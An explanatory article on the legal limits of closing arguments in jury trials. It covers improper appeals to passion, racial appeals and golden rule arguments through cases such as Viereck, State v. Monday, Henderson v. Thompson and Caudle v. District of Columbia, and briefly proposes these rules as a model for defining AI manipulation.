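# Improper Closing Argument: Forbidden Appeals to Juries and Their Use in Defining AI Manipulation

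## What is a closing argument, and what limits it?

A closing argument, which American lawyers also call a summation, is the speech in which each side's lawyer tells the jury, after all the evidence has been presented, what to conclude from it. For more than a century courts, mostly American ones, have ruled on which means of persuasion a lawyer may not use in closing. For example, a lawyer may not ask jurors to decide out of anger or pity, or personally assure them that a witness is honest. These rulings form a detailed body of law on fair and unfair persuasion, which makes them a possible model for defining manipulation by AI systems that argue for a conclusion to a person who must decide.

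### From opening statement to verdict

In a jury trial, the jurors decide what happened, and the judge tells them what law applies. Each lawyer may begin with an opening statement that previews the evidence without arguing about it. The side with the burden of proof (in a criminal case, the state) then calls witnesses and offers exhibits, and the other side's lawyer cross-examines the witnesses. The defence may present its own evidence but need not. The testimony and exhibits that the judge admits make up the record, and the jurors may use nothing else as proof. Closing arguments come after the evidence, usually before the judge instructs the jury on the law but sometimes after. The jurors then deliberate in private until they reach a verdict.

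The order of the speeches matters to lawyers because no one answers the last speaker. *Content of Opening Statements and Closing Arguments* (Smith and Tyner, 2012), a guide for North Carolina judges that Tyner updated in 2025, describes a rule that lets a defendant who offers no evidence both open and close the argument. If the defendant offers evidence, the state gets to do both. A North Carolina appeals court will order a new trial if a judge wrongly denies a defendant the last word. Elsewhere, the prosecutor always speaks last, according to *Trial Manual 11 for the Defense of Criminal Cases* (Amsterdam and Hertz, 2026).

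Closing arguments are not evidence, whatever order the lawyers speak in. In the trial reviewed in *State v. Bailey* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1975), the judge explicitly told the jurors not to treat the lawyers' arguments as evidence.

### Why the defence has a right to argue

Because closing arguments are not evidence, a judge might see no reason to hear them. New York law once let judges refuse to hear them in criminal trials without a jury, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Herring v. New York* (1975).

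The defendant was charged with attempted robbery. Allen Braxton, a former neighbour, testified that the defendant had asked him for money outside his home at about six in the evening and had swung a knife at him when he refused. The defendant said he had been at work, and his employer recalled seeing him there at about 5:30. When the evidence closed, the defence lawyer asked to be heard on the facts. The judge said that closing argument was now discretionary and declined to hear any. He found the defendant guilty, and the sentence was up to four years in prison.

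The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the refusal had violated the defendant's Sixth Amendment right to the assistance of counsel. A lawyer can present the case as a whole, draw inferences and point out the other side's weaknesses only after all the evidence is in. For the defence, the majority wrote, closing argument is "the last clear chance to persuade the trier of fact" that there may be reasonable doubt. The majority then outlined the argument the defence could have made, which would have compared two accounts already in the record. Braxton had testified that he and the arresting officer were together when they came across the defendant at about 6:45. The officer had testified that he and Braxton separated at about 6:30, and that an hour later he saw Braxton and the defendant on opposite sides of a street.

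Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the lack of a closing argument had almost no practical effect. The judge had heard every witness, could take notes, and had listened to the defence lawyer make most of the same points earlier in the trial, in a request to dismiss the charges. These are good reasons to doubt that this judge needed a summation, but they carry much less weight with jurors, a contrast Rehnquist himself drew. The majority admitted that nobody could know whether a closing argument would have changed the verdict. It based the right to give one on the premise that partisan advocacy on both sides is the best way to convict the guilty and free the innocent.

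The same opinion left judges plenty of control. They may cap the time, cut off repetition and stop a lawyer who strays too far from the issues.

### Reasonable inference

An invented case shows what a lawyer may do in a closing argument. A man stands trial for robbing a corner shop at knifepoint. The cashier identifies him in court. Camera footage shows a robber in a red jacket with a torn sleeve, and a police officer testifies to finding a jacket like it in the defendant's flat. The defendant does not testify, but his sister testifies that he was with her that evening.

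No witness has said that the jacket in the flat is the one in the footage, but the prosecutor may argue that it is, and that a sister has reason to protect her brother. The defence lawyer may argue that red jackets are common and that a cashier threatened with a knife was in no state to study a face. These are all reasonable inferences, meaning conclusions that the record can support, and a lawyer may urge them even though the other side disputes them. Writing as a federal prosecutor in *Criminal Law—Mirroring the Trial*, Grant (2019) calls staying within the evidence the most basic rule of closing argument. The rule follows from the purpose of a trial, because it would make no sense for a court to control carefully what jurors hear and then let lawyers add facts at the end. Lawyers may still use analogy and hypothesis, and may appeal to the jurors' common sense.

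The law is less settled on how far lawyers may stretch an inference. Indiana University's *Digest of Cases on the Propriety of Closing Arguments*, which covers civil trials, includes a 2006 New Jersey decision that allows lawyers to urge inferences that are improbable, illogical or even absurd. A 2004 California decision in the same collection leaves it to the jury to judge faulty reasoning. Kansas Courts (2020) hold prosecutors to a stricter standard, barring them from stacking one inference on another or speculating beyond what the admitted evidence supports.

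A lawyer's inference in closing argument needs some support in the record, but it need not be the best reading of it. Smith and Tyner discuss two North Carolina murder cases that show roughly how much support is needed. In one, the prosecutor argued that the defendant had told an associate about the killings in a phone call. No witness had described what the two men said, but phone records and the associate's behaviour afterwards suggested it, and the state's supreme court allowed the argument. In the other, the prosecutor told jurors it was "very possible" that the defendant would be free in fifty days if they found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The unrebutted evidence made release that soon highly unlikely, and the court ruled the remark improper.

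Lawyers may argue the law as well as the facts, but only the law as the judge gives it. An Oklahoma court held in 2000 that a lawyer who thinks the jury instructions are inadequate should ask the judge for more, not supply them in closing argument. In North Carolina, a lawyer may read to the jury from a relevant published decision, but not from a dissent, and may not suggest that the result of an earlier case settles the current one.

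### The forbidden moves

Back in the robbery trial, either lawyer could go wrong in several ways.

- An appeal to passion or prejudice asks for a verdict because of anger, fear, pity or bias and not because of proof on the disputed issue: "Convict him, or none of you will be safe walking home tonight."
- A golden rule argument asks jurors to put themselves in the place of a party or victim and decide as they would wish to be treated: "Imagine that knife at your own throat, and give the verdict you would want."
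- Vouching is a lawyer's personal assurance that a witness is truthful, or a hint that unseen information supports the witness: "I have spent hours with his sister, and I promise you she is honest."
- Unsworn testimony is a factual claim that a lawyer makes in argument without taking an oath or facing cross-examination: "He robbed two other shops that month," when no witness mentioned them.
- A misstatement of the law gives the jurors a false rule to apply: "It was up to him to prove that he was at his sister's."
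- A comment on silence turns the defendant's right not to testify into evidence of guilt: "An innocent man would have taken the stand."
- A personal attack goes after the opposing lawyer or a witness and leaves the evidence alone: "Her job is to fool you."

UNC School of Government's *Closing Arguments* (2025), a guide for prosecutors, lists a North Carolina case in which the prosecutor implied that jurors should convict a man of armed robbery to stop him from committing murder later. The appeals court found the argument improper.

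### Where the limits come from

Most of the rules come from appeals. The losing party complains about something the other lawyer said, and an appeals court decides whether the remark was proper and whether it mattered enough to overturn the verdict. Because courts develop the rules one remark at a time, the results are uneven, and Grant describes the whole field as "a series of hazy lines". In 1949, North Carolina's supreme court disapproved of a prosecutor who called the defendants "these two thieves", but in 1971 it accepted one who called a pair of defendants robbers, thieves, gunmen and killers.

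Some legislatures have put the core of the law into statutes. North Carolina's statute bars a lawyer from becoming abusive, bringing in personal experiences, stating a personal belief about the evidence or guilt, or arguing from matters outside the record. It also allows the lawyer to argue "any position or conclusion" on a disputed matter, based on analysis of the evidence.

Professional ethics rules also limit closing arguments. The American Bar Association (ABA), a private association of lawyers, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which are binding only once a state adopts them. Under Rule 3.4(e), a lawyer at trial may not allude to any matter that the lawyer does not reasonably believe is relevant or that admissible evidence will not support. Nor may a lawyer claim personal knowledge of disputed facts, except when testifying as a witness. The rule also forbids personal opinions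 on "the justness of a cause", a witness's credibility, a civil party's culpability, or the guilt or innocence of an accused. North Carolina has adopted this language, as has Kansas in Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.4*. The rule does not mention emotion or the golden rule, so the limits on those come mainly from decided cases.

The ABA also issues separate Criminal Justice Standards for prosecutors and defence lawyers in criminal trials. The current prosecution standards are the fourth edition, published in 2017, which the ABA urged state and local officials to follow in 2024. The court in *Patterson v. State* read an earlier edition as limiting prosecutors' arguments to the evidence and fair inferences from it. That edition also ruled out statements of personal belief, appeals calculated to inflame the jury, and arguments about the consequences of the verdict. The fourth edition is narrower on emotion,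 warning prosecutors against appeals to improper prejudices.

The American Bar Association's *ABA Standards for Criminal Justice* are advisory. The defence volume of the third edition (1993) describes itself as a guide to professional conduct, not a test of whether a conviction is valid. Judges still cite the standards when they review convictions, as Delaware's supreme court did in *Crosby v. State*, a robbery case.

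### Who is bound, and who gets watched

The limits apply to every lawyer who addresses a jury. The ABA's 1993 standards on closing argument were essentially the same for prosecutors and defence lawyers, and civil courts enforce much the same rules. In one Illinois injury case cited by Indiana University, the plaintiff's lawyer kept mentioning a recent, much-publicised $29.6 million verdict in another case. Although the trial judge sustained the objections, the appeals court thought the repetition had undermined the fairness of the trial.

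Yet the criminal decisions are overwhelmingly about prosecutors, largely because the Constitution's Double Jeopardy Clause bars a second trial after an acquittal. When a defence lawyer wins with an improper speech, no appeals court reviews it. Grant gives an extreme example from the 1955 trial of the men accused of murdering Emmett Till, a Black teenager, in Mississippi. Defence counsel told an all-white jury that every "Anglo-Saxon one of you" had the courage to free the defendants. The jury acquitted, and no higher court condemned the remark. Published criminal decisions are therefore a poor guide to which side breaks the rules more often. Civil cases don't have this imbalance because either party can appeal.

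Prosecutors also have a duty that other advocates do not. The comment to the ABA's rule on prosecutors, which TDCAA's *Rule 3.8* reproduces, gives them the responsibility of "a minister of justice", and the Supreme Court took the same view in *Berger v. United States* (1935). An older ethics code, excerpted in the University of Houston's *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, explains that prosecutors have this duty because they represent the state, make decisions that a private client would normally make, and work in a system that gives the accused the benefit of every reasonable doubt. A practical concern is that jurors may trust a prosecutor's word because of the office.

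### Other countries, and Athens

England, Canada and Australia have similar limits. English barristers may not offer the court a personal opinion on the facts or the law unless the court invites it or the law requires it. In *Boucher v. The Queen* (1955), the Supreme Court of Canada disapproved of a prosecutor for telling the jury he believed the defendant was guilty. *The Prosecutor*, a chapter in a Canadian legal ethics text, notes that appeals against conviction in Canada often challenge the prosecutor's conduct. In *Livermore v. The Queen* (2006), a New South Wales appeals court listed the usual faults, including material not in evidence, inflammatory comment and the prosecutor's personal opinions.

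The complaint behind these rules is much older than the common law. In the *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle objected that writers of speaking manuals taught little except how to work on the judges' feelings. He wrote that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity is like bending a ruler before using it. He approved of the law that forbade speakers to stray from the issue in the Areopagus, the Athenian court that tried deliberate homicide. But he did not think a speaker could do without emotion, and the second book of the *Rhetoric* explains at length how to arouse anger, fear and pity in an audience.

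## When does emotion in an argument become an improper appeal to passion or prejudice?

American courts face the same difficulty Aristotle did. They expect lawyers to speak with feeling, but they sometimes overturn a verdict because of the feeling a lawyer aroused. The U.S. Supreme Court described the line between proper and improper emotional appeals in a wartime case about paperwork.

### The *Viereck* test

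The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Viereck v. United States* (1943) was a paid propagandist for Germany. A 1938 law required agents of foreign principals to register with the Secretary of State and report every six months. Viereck registered and filed three reports between April 1940 and April 1941. Where the form asked for a comprehensive statement of his business, he wrote "Author and journalist". According to the evidence at trial, he also helped write speeches for members of Congress, and controlled and financed a publishing house that passed off German books as translations from French or Dutch. The government charged him with wilfully leaving such activities out of his reports.

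By the time of the trial, the United States was at war with Germany. "This is war, harsh, cruel, murderous war," the prosecutor told the jurors in closing. He said that people were at that moment plotting to kill them and their families. He told them the American people were relying on the jury for protection just as they relied on the men at the guns in Bataan, and he called on every juror to do their duty. The defence lawyer didn't object until the judge was instructing the jury, and the judge ruled that this was too late.

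The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to two because the trial judge had let the jury convict Viereck for keeping quiet about activities of his own. The majority read the statute as requiring him to report only what he did as an agent. The closing argument was not the ground for reversal, but the majority commented on it because the case was going back to the trial court. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the prosecutor had made an appeal "wholly irrelevant to any facts or issues in the case", and that its purpose and effect "could only have been to arouse passion and prejudice". Stone thought the judge should have stopped the speech without waiting for an objection, and that the speech might well have endangered the conviction by itself.

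Stone's description has two parts, irrelevance and an inflammatory purpose or effect. In Viereck's case, the jurors had to decide whether he had knowingly left something out of three forms, all of which he filed before the United States entered the war. The fighting in Bataan didn't make a deliberate omission any more or less likely, so it was irrelevant. But a remark that is only irrelevant, such as a story about a fishing trip, usually wastes time without appealing to the jurors' passions.

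Judges seldom know what a lawyer intended, so they tend to infer a remark's purpose by elimination. If the remark proves nothing and is likely to frighten the jurors, the lawyer probably meant to frighten them. This inference connects the two parts, and it depends on Stone's word "only". Stone's wording does not clearly cover a remark that bears on a real issue and also plays on the jurors' biases, because playing on those biases is not its only purpose.

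Justice Hugo Black, who dissented with Justice William O. Douglas, agreed that a prosecutor should not stir up passion, but said that "even a stirring eloquence" was not improper. He also quoted an appeals court's warning that it would be unfair to deny prosecutors oratorical emphasis while allowing the defence wide latitude.

### Insults, scripture, fear and money

Later courts have applied the same idea to several familiar kinds of argument, and the ruling on each usually depends on what the jury has to decide.

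Dehumanising names are the crudest kind of improper appeal. North Carolina's supreme court ruled in 1926 that a prosecutor should not have called a defendant a "human hyena", one of many animal comparisons that Smith and Tyner collect. Jurors learned nothing from the name about what the man had done, and it could make them care less about judging him correctly. Yet in 2004 the same court allowed a prosecutor to say that "he who hunts with the pack is responsible for the kill". The prosecutor was explaining the legal rule that a person who acts together with others is responsible for what they do. Courts also accept harsh labels that the evidence supports, such as "cold-blooded murderer" in a murder trial.

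Religious appeals give jurors a reason for a verdict that is unrelated to whether the verdict is right. In *State v. Bunning* (1994), North Carolina's supreme court disapproved of an argument implying that God would bless the jurors if they convicted a guilty man. The court has repeatedly warned lawyers that jurors must apply secular law, but it says it has found biblical arguments permissible more often than not. In 1998 it accepted a prosecutor's use of the proverb that the wicked flee when no one pursues them, because the defendant had fled and the proverb explained why the flight mattered.

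Prosecutors sometimes also try to frighten jurors about what the defendant will do next. In *State v. Berry* (2002), a murder case described by the UNC School of Government, the prosecutor told jurors who were not convinced of guilt to let the defendant go. He then warned women who were alone or defenceless, "don't be where he is". The court found this improper. Even if a defendant is likely to commit a future crime, that doesn't prove he committed the one he is charged with.

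The same argument can be proper at a capital sentencing hearing, where the jury has already convicted the defendant and the danger the defendant poses bears on the choice of punishment. North Carolina's courts have not distinguished the two stages very well. Smith and Tyner found that the state's supreme court had ruled both ways on whether arguments about a defendant's future crimes are proper before a conviction. In 2022 the state's intermediate appeals court let stand a claim that convicting a man would protect "every other vulnerable female in Edgecombe County". Smith and Tyner point out that the precedents behind such rulings came largely from sentencing hearings, which is a good reason to doubt the rulings.

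A "send a message" argument asks the jury to use one verdict to deter other people. North Carolina's supreme court held in *State v. Kirkley* (1983) that a prosecutor's argument of this kind was an improper personal viewpoint. A more basic problem is that convicting a defendant might deter others whether or not the defendant is guilty, so that benefit can't help jurors decide guilt. In a civil case where the jury may award punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, lawyers generally have much more room to talk about deterrence because it is part of what the jurors have to decide.

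Lawyers often combine this argument with a call for the jury to act as the conscience of the community. That phrase can refer to the jury's role or to the verdict the community supposedly needs. A prosecutor in North Carolina may tell jurors that "the buck stops here" and that they represent the community for the purposes of the trial, because both statements describe the jury's role. But the prosecutor may not say that the community needs a conviction. In Viereck's trial, the prosecutor made both kinds of appeal within a few sentences.

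Appeals to resentment of the rich or of big companies are improper for a similar reason, since a party's wealth usually has no bearing on whether it broke the law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), a price-fixing prosecution of oil companies, the Supreme Court condemned appeals to class prejudice but let the convictions stand. Wealth may matter if money was the motive, or if the jury must set punitive damages large enough to affect a wealthy defendant.

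### What lawyers may still do

A lawyer may still describe what the evidence proved in closing argument, even if the description is painful to hear. In *State v. Fletcher* (2001), North Carolina's supreme court saw nothing wrong with a prosecutor asking jurors to imagine a murder victim's fear and the pain of the stabbings. Asking them to imagine themselves as the victim would have been a golden rule argument. Lawyers may also show or play exhibits again during closing argument. The same court allowed a prosecutor to play the recording of an emergency call at a capital sentencing hearing, and it has allowed both sides to use photographs of victims already in evidence.

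Unflattering adjectives are also acceptable if the evidence supports them. In the 2022 case from Edgecombe County, the prosecutor called the defendant "obsessed", "angry" and "dangerous". The appeals court agreed that the words were derogatory but found evidence for each.

The same vividness becomes improper when no evidence supports it. In *State v. Reber* (2024), a child abuse case, the prosecutor suggested that the defendant might have infected the child with a disease or made her pregnant. North Carolina's supreme court ruled the suggestion improper because there was evidence of intercourse but none of disease or pregnancy. In a 2002 case, the court objected to a prosecutor's references to the Columbine school shooting and the Oklahoma City bombing. Neither event was in the record, and by mentioning them the prosecutor invited jurors to judge the defendant by what other people had done.

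Some questions are hard for a jury to answer without any feeling. In an injury case, the jury has to decide how much money to award for pain. In a North Carolina capital case, it may have to decide whether a murder was "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel", which is one of the circumstances that can justify a death sentence. If a lawyer in such a case made the suffering sound mild, the account would be less accurate without being more rational.

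Even race can be relevant. If a defendant chose a victim because of race, the prosecutor has to be able to say so. North Carolina's supreme court wrote in 2001 that an argument acknowledging race as a motive "may be entirely appropriate", although bringing race into a case where it is irrelevant is improper.

### The objection that emotion is part of judgement

Some legal scholars think the usual statement of the rule rests on bad psychology. Susan Bandes, a law professor who has written about emotion and law since the 1990s, argues that emotion is part of all legal judgement and that nobody can remove it to leave only reason. Todd Pettys, another law professor, has used psychological research to examine how emotion affects jurors' decisions.

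Their work supports a serious objection to telling jurors to put their feelings aside. Emotions contain judgements about the world. To be afraid of a man is partly to believe that he is dangerous, and to be angry with him is partly to believe that he did something wrong. Like beliefs that jurors reach calmly, these may be true or false, and well supported or not. If so, a judge who gives this instruction may be asking jurors to discard some of what they have understood. The instruction may also be one-sided in practice, because indignation at a crime can easily pass for common sense, while pity for the accused looks like passion.

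A defender of the rule can accept nearly all of this and reply that courts object to irrelevance rather than feeling, whatever their opinions say about "passion". The rulings mostly support this view. Both Fletcher's and Viereck's prosecutors gave emotional speeches. Fletcher's was allowed to evoke terror and pain because the victim's terror was part of the crime on trial. The appeal to the war in Viereck's trial was improper because the case was about incomplete forms.

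Bandes's own work on victim impact statements, in which victims or their families describe the harm a crime has done, is surprisingly close to this reply. She argued in 1996 that juries should not hear these statements in capital sentencing. She thought they encouraged the wrong emotions for that decision, such as hatred and a desire for revenge, and made it harder for jurors to hear the defendant's story. She did not object to the statements simply because they were emotional.

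So the objection applies more to the language courts use than to their decisions. Courts would be clearer if they told jurors which feelings are irrelevant to the question before them instead of telling them to have no feelings.

The corner-shop robbery shows a weakness in this reply. Suppose the defence accepts that a robbery happened and disputes only who did it. The cashier's terror is still formally relevant, because the state must prove every part of the crime, including the threat, but it doesn't show that the defendant was the robber. Jurors who have just relived the robbery may nevertheless feel a stronger need to convict someone, and the defendant is the only person they can convict. Courts tolerate this because lawyers can hardly try a violent crime without describing it. A remark can therefore be relevant to one issue but have most of its emotional effect on another. The Washington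 Supreme Court has dealt with the most serious version of this problem in cases about race.

### Racial appeals in *State v. Monday*

Open racial appeals are easy to condemn under the *Viereck* test. In 1931 the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial after a lawyer in a civil case asked for a verdict against a company based in Japan on the ground that "we" didn't like Japanese people and they didn't like "us".

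*State v. Monday* (2011) was nearly as blatant. In April 2006, a man in a long red shirt shot three people in downtown Seattle, killing one, in view of a video camera. The evidence against Kevin Monday, who is Black, was very strong. *Like Wolves in Sheep's Clothing* (Nelson and Stender, 2012) reports that two witnesses identified him before the trial, that police arrested him in similar clothes and found matching cartridges at his home, and that he confessed to the shooting.

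At trial, however, several witnesses contradicted their earlier statements, which the prosecutor blamed on a code of silence. While questioning one witness, a Black woman, he repeatedly pronounced "police" as "po-leese" and asked her about a street code against talking to them. In closing, he told the jury that the code was "black folk don't testify against black folk". The jury convicted Monday of murder and assault, and he received a 64-year sentence, according to the Federal Way Mirror's *Court reverses murder conviction over prosecutor's use of the race card* (2011).

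The witnesses' credibility was a legitimate issue, and the woman had agreed that some people won't talk to the police. But no evidence showed that Black people had a rule against testifying, so the prosecutor was asking jurors to discount witnesses because of their race. Eight of the nine justices voted to overturn the convictions. The dissenting justice found the pronunciation improper but saw nothing wrong with the references to a code, which he took to describe a common reluctance to name offenders.

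The harder question was whether the verdict could stand, given the video and the confession. Under Washington's ordinary test, a defendant must show that the prosecutor's conduct was improper and that it was substantially likely to have affected the verdict. If the defence lawyer did not object, the conduct must also have been so flagrant and ill-intentioned that no instruction from the judge could have undone the harm. Monday would probably have lost under that test.

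Five justices therefore adopted a different standard for cases in which a prosecutor's appeal to racial bias is flagrant or looks deliberate, and damages the defendant's credibility or weakens the presumption of innocence. The defendant no longer has to show that the appeal affected the verdict. Instead, the state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not. The majority decided that the state had not met this burden, even though Monday was on video. Chief Justice Barbara Madsen, concurring, found it unconvincing to claim that the evidence might have left room for doubt. She would have reversed any conviction in which the prosecutor deliberately introduced racial bias, however strong the evidence of guilt.

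Commentators disagreed about how much this difference mattered. Nelson and Stender expected the two approaches to produce much the same results, because they found it hard to imagine the state having better evidence than it had against Monday. Callahan (2012), in *Racial Bias and the Right to a Fair Trial*, argued that only Madsen's flat ban would be an adequate deterrent.

The court later adopted a rule very close to that ban. *State v. Zamora* (Johnson, 2022) concerned a prosecutor who kept asking potential jurors about unlawful immigration, border security and crimes by undocumented immigrants. The court vacated the convictions and held that race-based misconduct by a prosecutor can never be harmless. In *State v. Bagby*, the Washington Supreme Court (2023) applied the rule to a prosecutor who had repeatedly used the word "nationality", which is innocent in most settings, to set apart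 a Black defendant who was a U.S. citizen.

### The hard case: *Henderson v. Thompson*

The prosecutor in *Monday* had no evidence for what he said about Black witnesses. The 2022 civil case *Henderson v. Thompson* is much harder, because the lawyer's remarks had some connection to the evidence. Willie (2024) observes in *The Objective Observer Test and Racial Bias in Civil Jury Trials* that *Henderson* looks at first like an ordinary injury suit.

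Alicia Thompson, who is white, ran into the back of Janelle Henderson's car in 2014. Henderson, who is Black, has Tourette's syndrome, a neurological disorder that causes involuntary movements and sounds. She said the collision had made her symptoms much worse, and asked for about $3.5 million. Thompson admitted causing the collision, so the jury only had to decide damages. No juror was Black, and the only Black people in the courtroom were Henderson, her lawyer and her lay witnesses.

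In closing, Thompson's lawyer called Henderson "combative" and "confrontational" on the witness stand, and said that her own client, by contrast, had felt "intimidated" and had given genuine testimony. She suggested that the trial was happening because Henderson wanted $3.5 million. She found it interesting that three of Henderson's witnesses, all Black women, had described Henderson as the "life of the party" before the collision, almost as if someone had told them to. She proposed $60,000 if the jury found that the collision had aggravated Henderson's condition, and the jury awarded $9,200.

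Henderson asked for a new trial. The trial judge accepted that calling one woman combative and the other intimidated could raise racial bias. But the words described how the two had testified, and the judge said she could not forbid "language that is tied to the evidence". This is almost exactly the relevance reply. Jurors may consider a witness's manner when deciding whether to believe her, so the remark had a proper use and would probably have been acceptable under Stone's wording in *Viereck*.

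The Washington Supreme Court disagreed in *Henderson v. Thompson*, where Justice Montoya-Lewis wrote that the trial judge's reasoning was "exactly backward". The words "combative" and "confrontational" evoke the stereotype of the angry Black woman, and contrasting Henderson with Thompson cast Thompson, the driver who had caused the collision, as the victim. A race-neutral explanation does not cancel that effect and may even strengthen it, because people act on bias more readily when they can give a respectable reason for their actions.

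To reach this result, the majority relied on a judge's power to order a new trial when "substantial justice" has not been done, because it could not use the usual rule. In an ordinary Washington civil case, a party who wants a new trial because of the other side's misconduct must show that the conduct was improper and prejudicial, that they objected during the trial, and that the judge's instructions did not cure the problem. That rule also covers only misconduct by the winning party or the jury, and Henderson had technically won.

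Under its test, a judge considers how the trial would look to an objective observer who knows that implicit, institutional and unconscious biases, as well as deliberate discrimination, have influenced jury verdicts in Washington. The complaining party needs only enough evidence to support an inference that this observer *could* view race as a factor in the verdict. The judge must then hold a hearing and presume that race was a factor. Unless the other side proves that it was not, the judge must order a new trial. The lawyer's intentions do not matter. The court found that Henderson had shown enough for a hearing and sent the case to a different judge, but it did not order a new trial itself.

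Justice Sheryl Gordon McCloud agreed with the outcome and the test, but not with all of the majority's criticisms of Thompson's lawyer. She wrote that three witnesses' use of the same phrase was some evidence that they had prepared their testimony together. She also wrote that lawyers must be able to explore whether a witness has a financial interest in the case.

Her argument is stronger on both remarks. Jurors could draw the same inference from matching phrases if the witnesses were white, and nearly every injury plaintiff wants money. The majority could answer that "life of the party" is a common expression, so the inference was weak and the argument relied more on bias. Even so, a rule against such arguments would take away ordinary ways of testing testimony.

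"Combative" is different, because the lawyer could have made the same point without it. She could have read out the questions Henderson did not answer and let the jurors decide what they revealed, which would have kept all of the proof without most of the stereotype. The relevance reply therefore has to consider not only whether a remark bears on an issue, but also how much of its persuasive force comes from that bearing and how much from a bias unrelated to the case. American judges already make a similar comparison when deciding what evidence to admit. Under the federal rules, they may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

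The amended rule is harder to follow because a lawyer can check while speaking whether the record supports a statement, but can only guess how the statement will affect the jurors. Under the *Henderson* test, the side that benefited from the statement bears the risk of a wrong guess and may have to prove that the statement did not influence the jury's private deliberations.

Some claims have failed despite that burden. The Simbulans, who had emigrated from the Philippines, sued a hospital over the death of their newborn son and lost at trial. They argued that bias against their heritage had affected the verdict. The trial judge thought they had shown enough for a hearing, but the Washington Court of Appeals, applying *Henderson*, concluded that no objective observer could find that bias had affected the verdict.

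## Why may a lawyer not ask jurors to put themselves in a party's place?

A lawyer can make jurors partial by asking them to imagine that the case is their own. This is the golden rule argument, named after the moral rule that people should treat others as they would want to be treated.

Either side can ask jurors to put themselves in a party's place. *Over the Top*, a 2001 article by Benner and Carlson in the State Bar of Michigan's journal, gives an example from each. The plaintiff's lawyer asks jurors to treat the injured client as they would want him to treat them if they were "in his chair". The defence lawyer asks jurors whether they would want a big judgment to bankrupt them. A Delaware Courts handout describes a criminal case in which a prosecutor also effectively put jurors in the victim's place by referring to the sanctity of the home.

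In injury cases, lawyers often make this argument by asking jurors about price, such as what they would charge to go through the same pain. One lawyer asked jurors how much losing the use of their legs would mean to them. Lawyers can't make the argument proper by denying that they are making it. A federal appeals court disapproved of a lawyer who told jurors, "I don't want to ask you to place yourself in" the plaintiff's position. Both examples come from *Caudle v. District of Columbia* (Henderson, 2013), a federal appeals decision that explains the ban and takes it further than several other courts do.

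### *Caudle v. District of Columbia*

Five officers in the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, D.C., believed their lieutenant was discriminating against them because of race. In June 2006 four of them sent their commander an anonymous letter about it. Four days later the commander called a meeting of their whole unit and asked whether the officers could work together. Randall (2014), a law review comment also titled *Caudle v. District of Columbia*, adds that she shared parts of the letter there. That summer she reorganised the unit and made officers reapply for their jobs. None of the five returned to their old position, and they sued the city for retaliation, claiming it had punished them for complaining about discrimination.

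After a three-week trial, the officers' lawyer asked the jurors in closing whether they would "hesitate to speak up" if their boss would respond by calling a meeting with the entire office. The judge sustained the city's objection but refused to tell the jurors to disregard the question. Almost immediately the lawyer asked, "Wouldn't you think twice about complaining about workplace discrimination?" The judge sustained another objection but again gave no such instruction.

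When the lawyer discussed damages, she asked the jurors to "put yourselves in the plaintiffs' shoes" and consider how it would affect them to have their complaint broadcast to the office. This time the judge told the jurors that they had heard a golden rule argument and should not consider it. The lawyer ended by telling them that protecting the officers' right to complain would preserve everyone's rights. The jury awarded four of the officers a total of $900,000 and the fifth nothing.

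The trial judge let the verdict stand, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court ordered a new trial. Judge Henderson, quoting an earlier decision, wrote that a golden rule argument encourages jurors to give up their neutrality and "to decide the case on the basis of personal interest and bias". No court would let a plaintiff sit on the jury in her own case, however honest she was, because she would have something to gain. The officers' lawyer had asked the jurors to decide as if they, too, had something to gain.

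The court also had to decide whether the remarks had prejudiced the trial enough to justify another one. It thought the evidence was close. The officers had to prove the commander's motive from circumstantial evidence, and one of them conceded that he had never directly mentioned race when he complained to the lieutenant. The harm they described was largely stress, headaches, lost sleep and humiliation. The remarks concerned the central issues, and the judge's general instruction to decide without sympathy was one that jurors hear in virtually every trial.

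But the lawyer's persistence counted heavily against her. She made three of the four improper remarks after the judge had sustained an objection, and Henderson contrasted her with a lawyer who makes a single misstatement and stops. So although *Caudle* is good authority that golden rule arguments are improper, it is much weaker authority for ordering a new trial over just one.

### Damages and liability

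A civil jury usually decides whether the defendant is legally responsible (liability) and, if so, how much the defendant must pay (damages). Every federal appeals court that has considered golden rule arguments about damages forbids them, and Randall traces these rulings back to at least 1934.

The California Court of Appeal's *Allen v. Patel* (2025) shows why. Brenda Allen testified that a hotel owner had hit her and slammed her into a wall during a dispute over her room. Her lawyer, who was asking for $6 million, told the jurors to picture a well-dressed man arriving by limousine with that sum in briefcases. The man offers Allen the money, then tells her that in return he will take her husband's love, her dignity and her calm, and that she has no choice. The trial judge overruled one objection, sustained the next, and told the jurors to ignore the briefcase. They awarded a little over $1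 million.

The man in the story speaks only to Allen, and the lawyer never told the jurors to imagine themselves in her room. The California Court of Appeal still held that the story was a golden rule argument, because the lawyer had in effect asked the jurors whether they would accept $6 million to be in her position. Only the plaintiff's own suffering counts towards damages, so what other people would feel in her place is irrelevant. The court also repeated an older warning that each juror may become "a personal partisan advocate for the injured party", and may name a higher figure to avoid seeming to undervalue themselves.

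The price a juror would accept to be injured is also a poor measure of what an injured person should receive. Someone asked to sell their health in advance can refuse any offer, and many people would, but damages compensate a person who has already been hurt and never had the chance to refuse.

The appeals court upheld the order for a new trial in *Allen*, but the briefcase was only part of the reason. The lawyer had also presented graphic testimony about a bowel condition that no expert linked to the incident.

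Federal courts disagree about whether lawyers may make this appeal when arguing liability. The Fifth Circuit began the more permissive line of cases with *Burrage v. Harrell* (1976), which Randall describes. The plaintiff had missed his exit on an interstate highway and stopped or reversed in front of another driver, who faced an emergency. The defence lawyer asked jurors to put themselves in that driver's place. The Fifth Circuit allowed this because the jurors had to decide whether the driver had acted reasonably, and the trial judge had explained that standard quite fully.

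The Tenth Circuit took the same view in *Shultz v. Rice* (1986), a case about a doctor who injected a pregnant woman with a hormone before he had the result of her pregnancy test. Jurors who imagined themselves in his position could judge him on what he knew at the time. According to the FDCC (2017), an association of defence lawyers, the court applied the distinction again in a 2016 case about police officers accused of using unreasonable deadly force.

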